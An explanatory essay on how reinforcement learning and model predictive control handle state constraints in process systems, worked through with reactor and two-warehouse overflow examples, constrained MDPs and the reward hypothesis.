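# State constraints in reinforcement learning for process systems, compared with model predictive control

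## Process systems, reinforcement learning and the kinds of constraint

Process systems engineering is the branch of chemical engineering that deals with running complex processes, from a single reactor to a supply chain of factories and warehouses. An operator repeatedly decides how to set a valve or what to order, observing only part of what follows and never knowing exactly how the process will respond. The established way to automate the harder decisions is model predictive control (MPC), which computes each one from a mathematical model of the process. Over the last decade researchers have also tried reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns a decision rule by trial and error from a numerical score. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) reviews that decade of work and notes that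 standard RL does not guarantee that a process stays within its operating limits, a significant barrier to industrial use.

Bloor and colleagues list temperature limits and inventory capacities among the constraints that process applications often have to enforce strictly. In a reactor where the reaction gives off heat, the operator controls the flow of coolant and the feed of reactant, and has to keep the temperature below a maximum, above which the product degrades or the vessel is at risk. In a warehouse, a manager orders goods that arrive some days later, customers draw the stock down, and the building holds a fixed number of pallets. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (2020) lists three other difficulties with chemical processes: engineers have no precise model of the process, disturbances keep pushing it off course, and it can be sensitive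 enough that a badly specified constraint is dangerous.

### States, actions and return

The *state* is the set of quantities that describe the system now. For the reactor, these are temperature and concentration. For the warehouse, the state must include goods in transit as well as stock on hand, because future stock can differ greatly between two warehouses with equal stock now if only one has three lorries on the way. RL theory relies on the state being complete in this sense. This is the Markov assumption, which states that once the present state and action are known, information about the past does not improve the prediction of what comes next.

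The *action* is what the controller decides at a step, such as a coolant flow or an order quantity. One step of the process then reads

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, dₜ)

where s is the state, a the action and d a disturbance, meaning anything the controller does not choose, such as a change in feed quality or a rush of customers. In a small teaching example by Bloor and colleagues, a reactor sits at medium temperature and the controller selects high coolant flow. The temperature falls with 90% probability and stays where it is with 10%.

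A *policy* is a rule, often a neural network, that maps each state to an action. It differs from a fixed schedule of actions because it responds to whatever state the disturbances have produced.

After every step the controller receives a *reward*, a number such as the day's sales less the costs of purchasing and storage. The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode, one run from start to finish, and a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later rewards in that sum. Standard RL searches for the policy π that achieves

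max over π of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where E is the expectation, an average over starting states, disturbances and any randomness in the policy itself. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. For processes with a definite end, such as a batch, engineers frequently set γ to 1; for a process that runs indefinitely, a value below 1 keeps the sum finite. Control engineers usually write the problem as a cost to minimise, as Bloor and colleagues do, and reversing the sign turns one version into the other.

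That expression contains no term for a maximum temperature or a full warehouse. Bloor and colleagues start from a fuller statement of the control problem, with an objective, the dynamics, a limit on the actions, and a requirement that the state lie in a permitted set with at least a stated probability. When they recast this as a Markov decision process, the formal problem that standard RL solves, the limit on actions remains but the requirement on states does not. An overheated reactor then counts against a policy only to the extent that the reward is lower in that state.

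Before each action, MPC uses its model to predict the coming steps and searches for the sequence of actions with the best predicted result among those that keep the predicted states within their limits. It applies the first action of that sequence, measures the new state and solves the problem again. RL does most of its computing in training, and the trained policy responds almost at once. But the policy does not search for action sequences that keep the states within their limits before it acts, and *An Adjoint-based Neural Regulator for Real-Time Optimal Control with State Constraints* (2026) notes that such a policy does not by itself guarantee that states or inputs stay within their limits.

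### Limits on actions and limits on states

An *action constraint* limits the decision itself. For example, a valve can't open beyond fully open, and a supplier can ship only so many pallets a day. The controller can satisfy such a limit on its own when it chooses an action, sometimes simply by cutting off the excess. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to run the heat pump of a simulated house in Brussels. Their neural network can output any number, which the software clips to the range from −1 to 1 and rescales to a compressor setting between 0 and 1, so the heat pump never receives an impossible setting.

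A *state constraint* limits the states that the system may enter. *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management* (2024) writes such limits as g(sₜ) ≤ Kₜ, where g measures the use of a resource such as storage space, and the capacity Kₜ may change from one period to the next. Clipping cannot enforce these limits, because the controller chooses only actions, and the system's dynamics and disturbances determine which states follow.

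The delay between order and delivery can by itself make a controller unable to keep stock within its limit. Suppose a warehouse has room for 100 pallets and holds 70. Customers take 10 a day, the lead time is four days, and earlier orders will bring 30 pallets on each of the next three days. The stock reaches 90 at the end of the first day and would reach 110 at the end of the second. Today's order arrives on the fourth day, so even ordering nothing today cannot prevent the overflow. The orders of the past few days caused it, though each may have been well within the action constraint. The overflow also depends on demand, since the same deliveries would fit if customers took 25 pallets a day.

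States like this one, which are within the limit but cannot be kept there, are dead ends. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) finds them by dividing the possible states into a finite number of cells and deleting every cell from which no action is safe. Each deletion can leave other cells without a safe action, so the method repeats this step until every remaining cell has one. The remaining set is usually smaller than the set of states that satisfy the limit. For example, a warehouse with 70 pallets inside and 90 on the road satisfies its capacity limit, but that state would be deleted.

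Once a reaction releases heat faster than a fully open coolant valve can remove it, the reactor temperature keeps rising whatever the controller does. The controller therefore has to act before that point, so action constraints are part of what makes state constraints difficult to satisfy. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) makes the same point about moving machines: an optimiser that takes the actuator's limit into account can brake or reroute in time, whereas one that plans without the limit and trims the command afterwards may have too little force available.

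Sometimes no controller can satisfy the state constraint. The Brussels house studied by Liebeskind and colleagues has heating but no cooling, and a simulated run can begin with the rooms outside the comfort bounds. A control problem that forbids every violation then has no solution, so they had to use a very large penalty on discomfort even in the version of the problem that they call "hard".

### On average, with a stated probability, or at every step

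When disturbances are random, "the temperature must stay below the maximum" can mean several things. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, distinguish three levels of safety. At the lowest level, the method only encourages the system to respect the limit, through a penalty or a cap on the expected total of violations over a run. The middle level, a chance constraint, requires the limit to hold with at least a stated probability. The highest level requires it to hold at every step without exception. The probability in a chance constraint can apply to each step or to the whole run, which is an important distinction.

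An example shows how much these demands differ. Let c be 1 at a step where the system violates its limit and 0 otherwise, and let each run last 1,000 steps. One policy violates the limit 10 times in every run. Another has no violations in nine runs out of ten and 100 in the tenth. Under both policies, a violation is equally likely at every step.

| Requirement | In symbols | 10 violations in every run | None in nine runs, 100 in the tenth |
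|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total of at most 10 per run | E[c₁ + c₂ + … ] ≤ 10 | satisfies | satisfies |
| Each step clean with probability 99% | P(cₜ = 0) ≥ 0.99 for each t | satisfies | satisfies |
| Whole run clean with probability 90% | P(cₜ = 0 for all t) ≥ 0.90 | fails | satisfies |
| Every step clean | cₜ = 0 for all t, in every run | fails | fails |

The expected total is the same for both policies, but the people who work with them would certainly see a difference. Ten slight overflows a month may be a nuisance that a warehouse manages with a rented trailer, whereas nobody would operate a reactor that spends a hundred steps above its maximum temperature in one batch out of ten. The probability for a whole run does differ between the policies, but it is better for the one that overheats the reactor, because it reflects how many runs are spoiled and not how badly.

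Most constrained RL limits the expected total of violations, a formulation called the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). This is largely because an expected sum of violations has the same mathematical form as an expected sum of rewards, so the same learning methods apply to both. Bloor and colleagues consider limits in expectation "typically insufficient for most engineering systems".

A limit on the expected total of violations becomes closer to a limit at every step as the permitted total, or budget, shrinks. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the inequality that the probability of any violation during a run is at most the expected number of violations. A budget of 10 therefore implies nothing about that probability, which cannot exceed 1 anyway, while a budget of 0.05 guarantees that it is at most 5%. A budget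 of zero is as strict as a limit at every step, because violations are never negative and can average zero only if practically all of them are zero. The weakness of the expected total thus comes as much from the size of the budget as from the averaging. However, a tiny budget is hard to verify by testing. The second policy in the table would have a 39% chance of completing nine independent runs without a violation.

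The definition of c also matters. Liebeskind and colleagues measure discomfort in kelvin-hours, so a house one degree too cold for ten hours scores the same as a house ten degrees too cold for one hour. Treating the two as equal may be reasonable for comfort, but it would be a poor choice for a reactor.

*Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) gives a mathematical reason not to require every limit at every step. If a disturbance can take values of any size, some rare value will break any limit, so strict satisfaction becomes impractical. Wachi and colleagues also observe that near-certain safety usually comes with a lower reward. In the heat pump study, making comfort a hard limit, rather than only penalising discomfort, changed energy use by 7 to 33%. The choice among three algorithms, one MPC and two RL, changed it by at most 2% at the highest penalty on the study's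 main scale. The study simulated a single house with perfect weather forecasts, so these percentages will not carry over to a chemical plant.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard limits where a single violation would be catastrophic, and soft ones where the limit expresses a preference or the system can recover. On that advice, the reactor's maximum temperature is a hard limit, while the choice for the warehouse depends on whether surplus goods can wait in the yard or would spoil there. One system can also combine limits of different strengths. According to Brunke and colleagues, limits on inputs are typically hard, while limits on states may be soft. Even a hard limit can be violated if the model of the process is inaccurate. Liebeskind and colleagues point out that the strict version of MPC keeps a real building within bounds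 only as far as its model and forecasts are accurate.

### Safety during training and after deployment

RL also raises the question of when the limit has to hold, because the controller learns what an action does by taking it. This question hardly arises for a controller designed on paper. Many RL algorithms add random noise to the actions so that the controller tries different ones, and a controller that starts with no knowledge of a reactor has to supply too little coolant to learn that doing so is a mistake.

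Bloor and colleagues classify safety requirements by type and phase. The type is either statistical, meaning the limit holds in expectation, or hard, meaning it holds at every time step. The phase is either training, while the program explores, or deployment, once the policy has converged. They judge that process applications typically need hard safety in both phases, while standard constrained RL mainly offers statistical safety for the converged policy.

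Wachi and colleagues find a similar division among the algorithms they survey. Methods that limit total violations are usually designed to satisfy the limit after convergence and only encourage safety before then. Methods designed to guarantee safety during training typically use a limit at each step. This pairing makes sense because a learner usually estimates an expected total from its own experience, including violations. It can check a limit at each step before it acts, provided it has some prior knowledge of what the action will do.

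Training in a simulator avoids physical danger until the policy runs on the real plant. Some projects continue training there, so mistakes made during learning happen in real equipment. Bloor and colleagues describe one such project by Petsagkourakis and co-workers on bioprocesses, in which a policy first trains extensively on an approximate model and then adapts to the true process from batch to batch.

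Another option is offline RL, which learns only from existing plant records and takes no exploratory actions. Its estimates become unreliable for combinations of state and action that are missing from those records. A well-run reactor spends little time near its maximum temperature, so its records are likely to contain the least data near that limit, where data matters most for the policy.

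## Why maximising reward can overfill a warehouse

A company receives 100 units of goods every day and stores them in two warehouses. Handling costs $1 a unit at warehouse A, which holds 200 units, and $3 a unit at warehouse B, which has ample room. Each warehouse ships up to 60 units a day to customers. Both start empty, and the capacity limit applies to the stock left after the day's shipping. The controller decides how many of the 100 units go to A and sends the rest to B. Its reward is the negative of the day's handling cost. In *Safe Deployment of Reinforcement Learning Using Deterministic Optimization of Trained Neural Networks*, Burtea and Tsay warn that an RL algorithm can send all goods to the cheapest warehouse even though that warehouse will eventually fill up.

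### Thirty days of deliveries

If a units go to A, the day's cost in dollars is

a + 3(100 − a) = 300 − 2a

Each unit sent to A instead of B saves $2, so the policy with the highest return sends all 100 units to A every day. A ships only 60 of them, so its stock grows by 40 a day and reaches its capacity of 200 units on day 5. A would have to hold 240 units on day 6 and 1,200 on day 30, which is 1,000 more than fit. The handling bill for the 30 days is $3,000.

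The cheapest plan within capacity depends on how much A can accept. Over 30 days, A can ship at most 30 × 60 = 1,800 units and have 200 left at the end, so it can take 2,000 of the 3,000 units. The other 1,000 must go to B, for a total cost of 2,000 × $1 + 1,000 × $3 = $5,000. One plan with this cost sends everything to A for five days, then 60 units a day to A and 40 to B. Another sends about 67 units a day to A throughout and fills A only on the last day.

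| Plan | Cost over 30 days | Stock in A on day 30 | Within capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to A | $3,000 | 1,200 | no |
| Everything to A for 5 days, then 60 a day | $5,000 | 200 | yes |
| 60 a day to A from the start | $5,400 | 0 | yes |
| Everything to B | $9,000 | 0 | yes |

The overfull plan costs $2,000 less than the best plan within capacity, because each of the 1,000 units of overflow saves $2. An RL algorithm that works perfectly will therefore find the overfull plan.

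### What the objective leaves out

Standard RL compares policies only by expected return. A return of −3,000 is higher than a return of −5,000, so RL chooses the plan that overfills A. This comparison is based on the RL researcher Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which says that one can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single number received along the way. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the exact conditions a person's preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold, and limits such as a warehouse's capacity are among the cases that are hard to fit to those conditions.

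Many RL algorithms find their policy through the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action in terms of the values of the actions that can follow it:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

Q*(s, a) is the best expected return available after action a in state s, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the next action. The maximum is taken over actions, so the algorithm can enforce an action constraint by leaving impossible actions out of the search. The dynamics, however, determine the next state. The equation values a state with 1,200 units in A like any other, based only on the rewards that follow it.

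In the example, the reward does not depend on stock, so the equation is easy to solve by hand. With γ at 1, the value of every state is −$100 times the number of days left. On the morning of day 6, with 25 days to go, the value is −$2,500 whether warehouse A is full or empty. Free space does not raise the value, so the algorithm has no incentive to preserve it.

A longer horizon, a different discount factor or more data would not change this. Dynamic programming, which Bloor and colleagues describe, is the classical method that solves the Bellman equation exactly from a complete model of a small enough system. It would send everything to A as well. Policy search, which they also describe, skips the equation and adjusts the policy's parameters directly to raise the return. It leaves out the capacity too, because the return is its only score. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a popular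 RL algorithm, is not intended to consider or satisfy constraints, according to a footnote in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018).

### No forecast when the policy acts

On the morning of day 6, anyone who knows the rules of the example can predict the overflow, because 200 units in stock plus 100 arriving minus 60 shipped makes 240. A model-free policy doesn't do this calculation. Model-free RL learns from records of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, without building a model of how an action in one state leads to the next. After training, the policy takes the current stock levels as input and outputs an allocation. Any information about overflow in its parameters must have come from the reward during training.

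Some RL methods learn a model. In the Dyna architecture, which Bloor and colleagues use as their main example of model-based RL, the learned model generates simulated experience to supplement real experience, so the algorithm needs fewer trials on the actual system. But the extra experience still trains the same sort of policy to maximise the same sort of return. Even a perfect forecast of 240 units makes no difference unless the controller compares it with the 200-unit limit. Standard model-free RL includes neither the forecast nor the limit.

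### Learning about overflow by causing it

Even if the designer adds a penalty for overflow to the reward, the learner discovers the penalty only by incurring it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) points out that common exploration methods make no attempt to avoid danger. For example, epsilon-greedy occasionally picks an action at random, and R-max treats unexplored actions as good, which leads it to try them.

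Warehouse A seldom overflows until the policy begins to improve. An untrained policy that splits the goods at random sends A 50 units a day on average, fewer than the 60 it can ship, so A seldom fills up. As training shifts more goods to A because it is cheaper, A starts to overflow. These overflows come late in each run. Sending everything to A earns a better reward on each of the first five days, and the charge arrives on day 6, after five days of decisions have contributed to it. The algorithm usually needs many runs, and therefore many overflows, to trace the charge back to those decisions.

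An overflow in a simulator wastes a little computing time, but at a real warehouse it leaves goods standing in the yard. Amodei and colleagues suggest letting a learner explore freely only where it can recover from even the worst action. In this example, that region includes every state with 100 units or fewer in A. No single day's decision can cause an overflow from there, since even if 100 new units arrive, at most 140 remain after shipping. But drawing the region's boundary requires knowing the capacity and the shipping rate, which the learner was supposed to do without.

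### How a simulator can hide the fault

Most projects train in a simulator for this reason, but a simulator can omit a physical limit. Suppose the programmer updates A's stock by adding arrivals and subtracting shipments, but forgets the 200-unit limit. Training appears to go well, with the cost per run levelling off near $3,000. Tests on fresh runs also give $3,000, because they use the same code, which lets a building for 200 units hold 1,200. Nobody notices the error until the sixth day at the real site, when there is no room for 40 units.

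After that, the real warehouse also behaves in ways the simulator never did. Lorries waiting to unload may block the gates and reduce shipping below 60 a day. The stock reading stays at 200 while the queue outside grows, so a policy with no input for the queue sends another 100 units every morning.

Including the capacity in the simulator may not expose the fault. A programmer may cap the stock at 200 and let the code discard the rest. A graph of the stock then looks normal, and the bill is still $3,000 because the simulator has discarded 1,000 units at no charge. People reading the graph may not notice unless they check that units received equal units shipped plus units in stock.

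Training runs can also be too short to reveal an overflow. If each run lasts five days, sending everything to A ends with exactly 200 units in stock, which is within capacity, and is the cheapest plan for those five days. Even with a correct simulator and a large penalty for overflow, this policy would never overflow in training and would score best. The overflow appears only when the policy runs for longer than it did in training.

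Someone who checks the states as well as the reward, and runs the simulation for long enough, can easily catch all three mistakes. A warehouse's capacity is, after all, known. Amodei and colleagues are less hopeful about simulators in general. They think some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, because simulators cannot perfectly capture many complex situations.

### Is the reward to blame?

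In AI safety research, the overfull warehouse is a case of reward misspecification. Amodei and colleagues distinguish accidents caused by a wrong objective, which would happen "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", from accidents that happen during learning although the objective is right. The second kind includes unsafe exploration, and industrial control is among their examples of it. An objective that covers only one aspect of the environment implicitly treats the others as unimportant, so they suggest that the designer should have written something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". A 2025 survey by Bloor and colleagues shows that both problems remain open in process control. It assigns them to two overlapping fields: constrained RL, which builds limits into the learning problem, and safe RL, which tries to prevent violations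 during learning. It also lists unsafe exploration among the barriers to industrial use. The warehouse is an easy case in this literature because its limit is known. Amodei and colleagues worry more about the many limits that nobody thinks to list, and MPC has no obvious advantage there because an engineer has to write down its constraints too.

If the reward is wrong, one can reasonably argue that RL did its job, since the company asked for low handling costs and got them. Some tasks in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for RL, score an agent on something its reward leaves out. The paper concedes that this can seem unfair, but argues that designers do make such mistakes and that people therefore want a system to follow the spirit of an objective rather than the letter. It also distinguishes between kinds of error. A learner that misjudges A's shipping rate may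 lose reward and so has a reason to improve, but it has no such reason to correct a faulty reward.

The arithmetic for the two warehouses largely supports the objection. MPC with the same cost and no capacity limit would also send everything to A. If the reward includes a large enough charge for overflow, the $5,000 plan has the highest return, and a good RL algorithm should find it or another that costs the same. So maximising reward is not in itself the problem. The objection goes too far only if it implies that one can always turn a limit into a reward, or that doing so is as easy as stating the limit.

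#### Limits on an average

Suppose that the day's 100 units travel as one load that cannot be split, and that A's owner accepts at most 60 units a day on average. The best policy that ignores the past sends the load to A with probability 60% each day, at an average cost of 0.6 × $100 + 0.4 × $300 = $180. No charge on each unit sent to A makes this policy the single best one. If the charge is below $2, A is cheaper and gets every load, and if it is above $2, B gets every load. At exactly $2, a load costs $300 either way, so all policies tie, including the one that always uses A.

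*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives this argument in general form. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is always optimal. With a limit on an expected total, every deterministic policy may be worse than one that randomises, so adding the two signals together with fixed weights does not work in general. The essay concludes that one cannot recast constrained problems as ordinary ones *with the same states and actions*. That condition matters because, if the state includes a count of recent loads, a policy can send three loads in five to A without randomising. This would probably also avoid a practical problem the essay mentions, that randomised decisions are hard to sell to customers and engineers.

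Bowling and colleagues trace the difficulty to an axiom called independence. Under this axiom, if someone prefers one option to another, mixing both with the same third option should not reverse the preference. A limit on an average can reverse it. The company prefers sending everything to B over sending everything to A, because only the B plan keeps the average use of A's space within the limit of 60 units. If each plan is now mixed with sending everything to B, using a coin toss each day, the A plan uses 50 units of A's space on average, which is within the limit, and costs an average of $200 a day. The B plan is unchanged by the mixing and still costs $300. The company now prefers the mixture that contains A, a reversal that no expected sum of rewards can reproduce.

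#### Limits at every step

The capacity of warehouse A applies every day, so the argument about averages does not cover it, but a different axiom, continuity, does. If no saving can justify an overflow, the company prefers the $5,000 plan to the $9,000 plan that sends everything to B, and prefers both to a plan that overfills A. Continuity then requires that some gamble between the $5,000 plan and the plan that overfills A be exactly as good as the $9,000 plan.

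A reward always creates such a gamble. Suppose the reward makes an overfull run cost $1,000,000. A gamble with probability q of overflow and otherwise a cost of $5,000 is as good as the certain $9,000 when

5,000(1 − q) + 1,000,000q = 9,000

which gives q of about 0.4%. To save $4,000, a policy that maximises this reward will accept any smaller risk of overflow. A larger charge lowers the acceptable risk but never brings it to zero. Someone who truly refuses every such exchange has preferences that no finite reward can express.

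Bowling and colleagues show that the reward hypothesis holds exactly when preferences obey their axioms, and they do not count constrained problems as a refutation. A defender of the hypothesis can therefore reply that a goal that breaks the axioms is not sensible. This reply has some merit, because companies that call a limit absolute still run plants that could violate it, and very few would spend their whole budget to reduce a one-in-a-billion risk. But a company that accepts a risk of one run in a thousand, and no more at any price, has again set a limit on an average, in this case the average number of spoiled runs, so the difficulty with ties returns.

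#### What a reformulation needs

Other limits require more information in the state. Suppose the city lets the company store up to 500 unit-days of goods in the yard each month, where one unit stored for one day counts as one unit-day. The right decision today depends on how much of that allowance remains, which can't be determined from today's stock alone. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu study budgets of this kind, which a controller must never exceed. They prove that policies based on the ordinary state are not sufficient, but that adding the running total to the state is enough and allows the problem to be converted into an unconstrained one.

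*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) reports similarly mixed results for rewards that depend only on the present state and action. For some tasks, no such reward exists. One example, similar to a counterexample in the paper, is a rule that two depots must use different carriers, with no preference about which depot uses which. A reward that makes both carriers equally good at each depot also makes it acceptable for both depots to use the same one. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a suitable reward exists and, if so, construct it, at least in a finite environment that the designer knows precisely.

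In the two-warehouse problem, the state constraint can be rewritten as a simple action constraint. If A holds s units in the morning, the stock after shipping stays within 200 as long as the controller sends at most 260 − s units there. A policy that sends as much as it can to A under this rule follows the $5,000 plan of 100 units a day for five days, then 60. But to write the rule, the designer has to know the capacity and predict the next day's stock, which requires a model, however small. With a lead time of several days and uncertain demand, the designer would have to predict further ahead. The objection that the designer should have specified the problem better is therefore correct, but a better specification often contains much of what an MPC engineer would have written.

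Keeping the limit separate from the reward is also more practical. The warehouse manager knows that A holds 200 units but probably doesn't know how large the reward's penalty should be for each unit above that. The right penalty also depends on other prices. If B raises its fee from $3 to $6, each unit diverted to A saves $5 instead of $2, and a penalty that used to prevent overflow may no longer do so, even though A's capacity hasn't changed.

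### Overflow with a price, and limits without one

Overflow sometimes has a real price, which then belongs in the reward. Suppose the company can rent space next to A for 10 cents per unit per day. Sending a unit to A when it is full saves $2, but adds to the rented stock for the rest of the month because A is already shipping all it can. A unit sent on day 11 needs 20 days of rent, or $2, so the company breaks even. From day 12, the rent is less than the saving. The cheapest plan therefore keeps A within its 200 units through day 11 and sends everything there afterwards. It costs $4,240 ($3,480 in handling and $760 in rent), compared with $5,000 for the best plan that never rents.

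A hard limit of 200 would be a mistake here because it would forbid a purchase that saves the company $760. However, a correct price is not quite enough, because the plan leaves 760 units in rented space on day 30 and the reward does not include their rent for the following month. A company that keeps trading should count that rent too, either by using a longer horizon or by adding a charge for goods still in rented space at the end.

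Other limits, such as the weight a warehouse floor can bear or the quantity of solvent a fire permit allows in the building, have no such price. *Position* (2025), which urges deep-learning researchers to use constraints instead of fixed penalties, makes a similar distinction. It says a penalty is often the more natural choice for something one wants to discourage or trade off against performance, especially where no clear threshold exists, but argues against turning a non-negotiable requirement into a trade-off merely because a penalty is convenient.

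The paper also acknowledges that constraints make training harder. The algorithm has to estimate from samples whether the policy meets them, and it may oscillate or diverge. A policy that meets a constraint on the training data may still violate it on new data, though the paper adds that penalties are no better in this respect. Writing a controller's limit as a constraint therefore makes the intention clear but does not ensure that the learned policy will stay within it.

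One warehouse can have both kinds of limit. Warehouse A might hold 200 units on its shelves and another 50 in rented trailers, and its fire permit might limit the total to 250. The trailer rent should then be part of the reward, and the 250-unit limit should be a constraint.

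## How model predictive control enforces constraints

Model predictive control enforces a limit, such as warehouse A's capacity of 200 units, by including it in an optimisation problem that a computer solves before every action. The engineer has to supply both the numerical limit and a model that predicts the states each action leads to.

### One problem for every decision

The controller looks n steps ahead, a distance that control engineers call the *horizon*, and searches for the actions a₀, a₁, … , aₙ₋₁ that achieve

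min ℓ(s₀, a₀) + ℓ(s₁, a₁) + … + ℓ(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + V(sₙ)

Here s₀ is the present state, the *stage cost* ℓ is the cost of one step, and the *terminal cost* V estimates the cost after the horizon. This objective resembles the return in RL with the sign reversed, but MPC differs in the conditions it places on the search. The textbook *Model Predictive Control* (Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl, 2017) gives these conditions in general form, and for warehouse A they are short.

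| Part of the problem | In symbols | For warehouse A |
|---|---|---|
| Stage cost | ℓ(sₖ, aₖ) | 300 − 2aₖ dollars |
| Model | sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, aₖ) | sₖ₊₁ = sₖ + aₖ − 60 |
| Action constraint | aₖ in a set U | 0 ≤ aₖ ≤ 100 |
| State constraint | sₖ in a set X | sₖ ≤ 200 |
| Terminal set | sₙ in a set X_f | sₙ ≤ 200 |

The model in the third column holds as long as A has 60 units to ship. The terminal set is an extra requirement on the last predicted state. In this warehouse it is no stricter than the ordinary limit, but in some reactors it has to be.

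Suppose A holds 180 units in the morning and the horizon is three days. The controller measures the stock and predicts that tonight's stock will be 180 + x − 60 if it sends x units to A today. The state constraint requires

180 + x − 60 ≤ 200

so x can be at most 80. Over three days A can ship 180 units and has room for 20 more, so it can take 200 of the 300 units that arrive. Several plans do this, all at a cost of $500. If the software breaks ties in favour of early savings, the best plan is to send 80 units today and 60 on each of the next two days.

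The controller then sends 80 units to A and 20 to B, and discards the rest of the plan. The next morning it measures the stock again and solves a new problem. If A has shipped 60 units as predicted, the stock is 200 and the new cap is 60. If A has shipped 70, the stock is 190 and the cap is 70. Repeating this cycle from an empty warehouse produces the $5,000 plan.

MPC is also a policy, since it assigns an action to every state. For warehouse A, it matches the earlier rule of sending as much as the cap of 260 − s units allows. Rawlings and colleagues point out that without uncertainty, dynamic programming would give the same action, but it would have to calculate the action for every possible state in advance. This is infeasible for most processes with more than a few state variables. MPC calculates the action only for the current state. It also adapts easily to a new limit. If repairs reduce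 A's capacity to 150 units, changing one number is enough to keep the next plan within that limit. An RL policy would need retraining unless capacity was already one of its inputs.

### How oil companies came to use it

*A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) reports that researchers had described controllers of this kind by 1963. Engineers at Shell Oil developed *dynamic matrix control* (DMC) in the early 1970s and first applied it in 1973. DMC predicts a temperature or a composition from a weighted sum of past valve changes, using weights that engineers obtain by testing the plant. It then chooses the next valve changes by least squares, the method commonly used to fit a line to data.

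The version of DMC that Shell published in 1979 had no constraints. A companion paper described a way to handle valve limits by adding an equation to the model whenever a predicted valve position came close to its limit. In France, Richalet and co-workers had meanwhile built a controller that checked limits on inputs and outputs as it searched for a solution. In 1983, Shell's engineers presented a more systematic method, *quadratic dynamic matrix control* (QDMC). It solves a quadratic programme, which minimises a sum of squares subject to linear inequalities that include the limits on inputs and outputs. For a linear model, this is one of the simplest kinds of optimisation problem, and standard software solves it readily. Shell's engineers tested QDMC on a furnace, where it adjusted the fuel pressure in three burners to control the temperature at three points, and reported good results on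 problems with up to 12 inputs and 12 outputs.

Process companies had a financial reason to care about constraints, because the most profitable way to run a unit often lies where several limits meet. The optimal control theory of the 1960s mostly left constraints out, which Qin and Badgwell list among the reasons it had little effect on the process industries. Richalet's group argued that holding a temperature steadier brings little benefit in itself, and that the profit comes from moving the target closer to a limit once the control is steady enough not to cross it. On a column that separates the products of an oil-cracking unit, they reported a gain of $150,000 a year from a higher flow of the lighter product.

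A typical plant runs MPC about once a minute. Slower programs above it set economic targets every hour or day, and simple controllers below it adjust the valves every second. Rawlings and colleagues also describe *economic MPC*, which puts prices directly into the stage cost, as in the warehouse example.

### When A ships less than predicted

MPC applies the constraint to predicted states. If A ships 50 units today instead of 60, the real stock tonight is 180 + 80 − 50 = 210, even though the plan was feasible and the solver worked correctly. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* when they write that MPC can guarantee constraint satisfaction with respect to a particular model.

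Measuring the stock again each morning limits the excess but may not remove it. With 210 units in stock, the controller's model still predicts that A will ship 60, so the controller sends 50. If A ships only 50 again, the stock will stay at 210, 10 units over A's limit, until someone corrects the model. This is still better than the policy that maximised reward alone, which added 40 units a day.

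Industrial controllers commonly correct for this by treating the gap between prediction and measurement as a constant disturbance. The controller predicted 200 units and measured 210, so it adds 10 to its next prediction. It then sends 40 units, A ships 50, and the stock returns to 200.

The correction works here because the error is the same every day. Qin and Badgwell describe a harder case, a refinery unit with four reactor beds in series, each with its own maximum temperature. A typical MPC model of the time assigned a separate constant disturbance to each bed. But a disturbance in the first bed eventually reaches the three beds downstream, so the controller corrects for it in each bed only after that bed has begun to respond. In the late 1980s, engineers at Shell's French research centre developed a controller with a richer model of disturbances, partly to deal with such units.

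Qin and Badgwell also warn that engineers generally cannot expect a model fitted to plant tests to predict accurately outside the range of the test data. Few plants run tests close to a dangerous limit, so the model may be least accurate near that limit, where the constraint matters most. Offline RL has much the same problem when it learns from plant records.

A prediction can also start from the wrong state. If the computer records 180 units but 195 are on the shelves, sending 80 results in a stock of 215 instead of the predicted 200, even though A ships exactly 60. In chemical processes, predictions often start from estimated concentrations because no instrument measures them.

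### Deliveries already on the road

So far the goods have reached the warehouse on the day of the decision. Suppose instead that the company has to choose the warehouse when the goods leave the factory, and that today's load arrives on the third day. One morning A holds 180 units, and loads of 100 are due there today and tomorrow. The stock will be

180 + 100 − 60 = 220 tonight

220 + 100 − 60 = 260 tomorrow night

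No new order can prevent this, because the goods are already on the road. Sending nothing today brings the stock back to 200 on the third night, but the stock still violates the limit on the first two. The optimisation problem is then *infeasible*, meaning that no plan satisfies all its constraints, and the solver returns an error instead of an action. *Introduction and Overview* (2019), a set of lecture slides on MPC, lists among the method's main difficulties that a problem solvable today may become infeasible at a later step.

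A person would probably phone a driver and redirect the lorry to B. MPC can do this only if its model includes redirection as an action.

A controller that predicts only one day ahead gets into this position easily. Suppose that two mornings earlier A held 100 units, with loads of 100 due that day and the next. A one-day horizon covers only that night's stock, which no new order can affect. The capacity therefore does not restrict that morning's order, and the controller chooses the cheapest one, as unconstrained RL would.

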